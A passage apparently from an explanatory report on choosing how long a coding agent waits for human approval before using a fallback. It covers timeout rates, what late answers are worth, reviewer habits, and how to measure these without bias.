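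A longer timeout might not be the right response, though. As the same reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and they wrote fewer comments per review. Yu and colleagues suspect that growing backlogs and habit made the checks less careful, but they can't rule out that the agents' code improved. If the checks did become less careful, the answers were less useful as well as slower, which is a reason to wait less time for them.

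The main figure to watch is the share of requests that time out. For the code question, the assumed curve predicts 23%. In a batch of 100 such questions, a share between about 15% and 31% could differ from that prediction by chance alone.

A real rise in timeouts can mean that the timeout should be either longer or shorter. If the median response time doubles, the share of requests that time out rises to 33%, and the best timeout rises slightly, to 19 minutes. If the share of requests that nobody ever answers doubles, 32% time out, but the best timeout drops to 13 minutes. The timeout counts are almost the same, but the two cases can usually be distinguished by when people first saw each request, because a broken notification leaves requests unseen, while a busy developer sees them and answers late.

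The company should also track how often late answers contradict the fallback. The calculation for the code question uses a 20% chance that the agent chooses wrongly. If 40% of late answers pick the other library, an answer is worth $19 and the timeout should be about half an hour. If only 5% do, an answer is worth $1.50, which is less than the $2 cost of interrupting the developer, so the agent should stop asking.

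This share is unreliable when there are few late answers. If 5 out of 20 contradict the fallback, the true share could be from about 11% to 47%. Late answers may also be unrepresentative, because people who object to what the agent did have more reason to reply, while others may accept a choice they would not have made. To reduce both problems, the company can pick some timed-out requests at random and ask the approver to decide on them without showing what the agent did.
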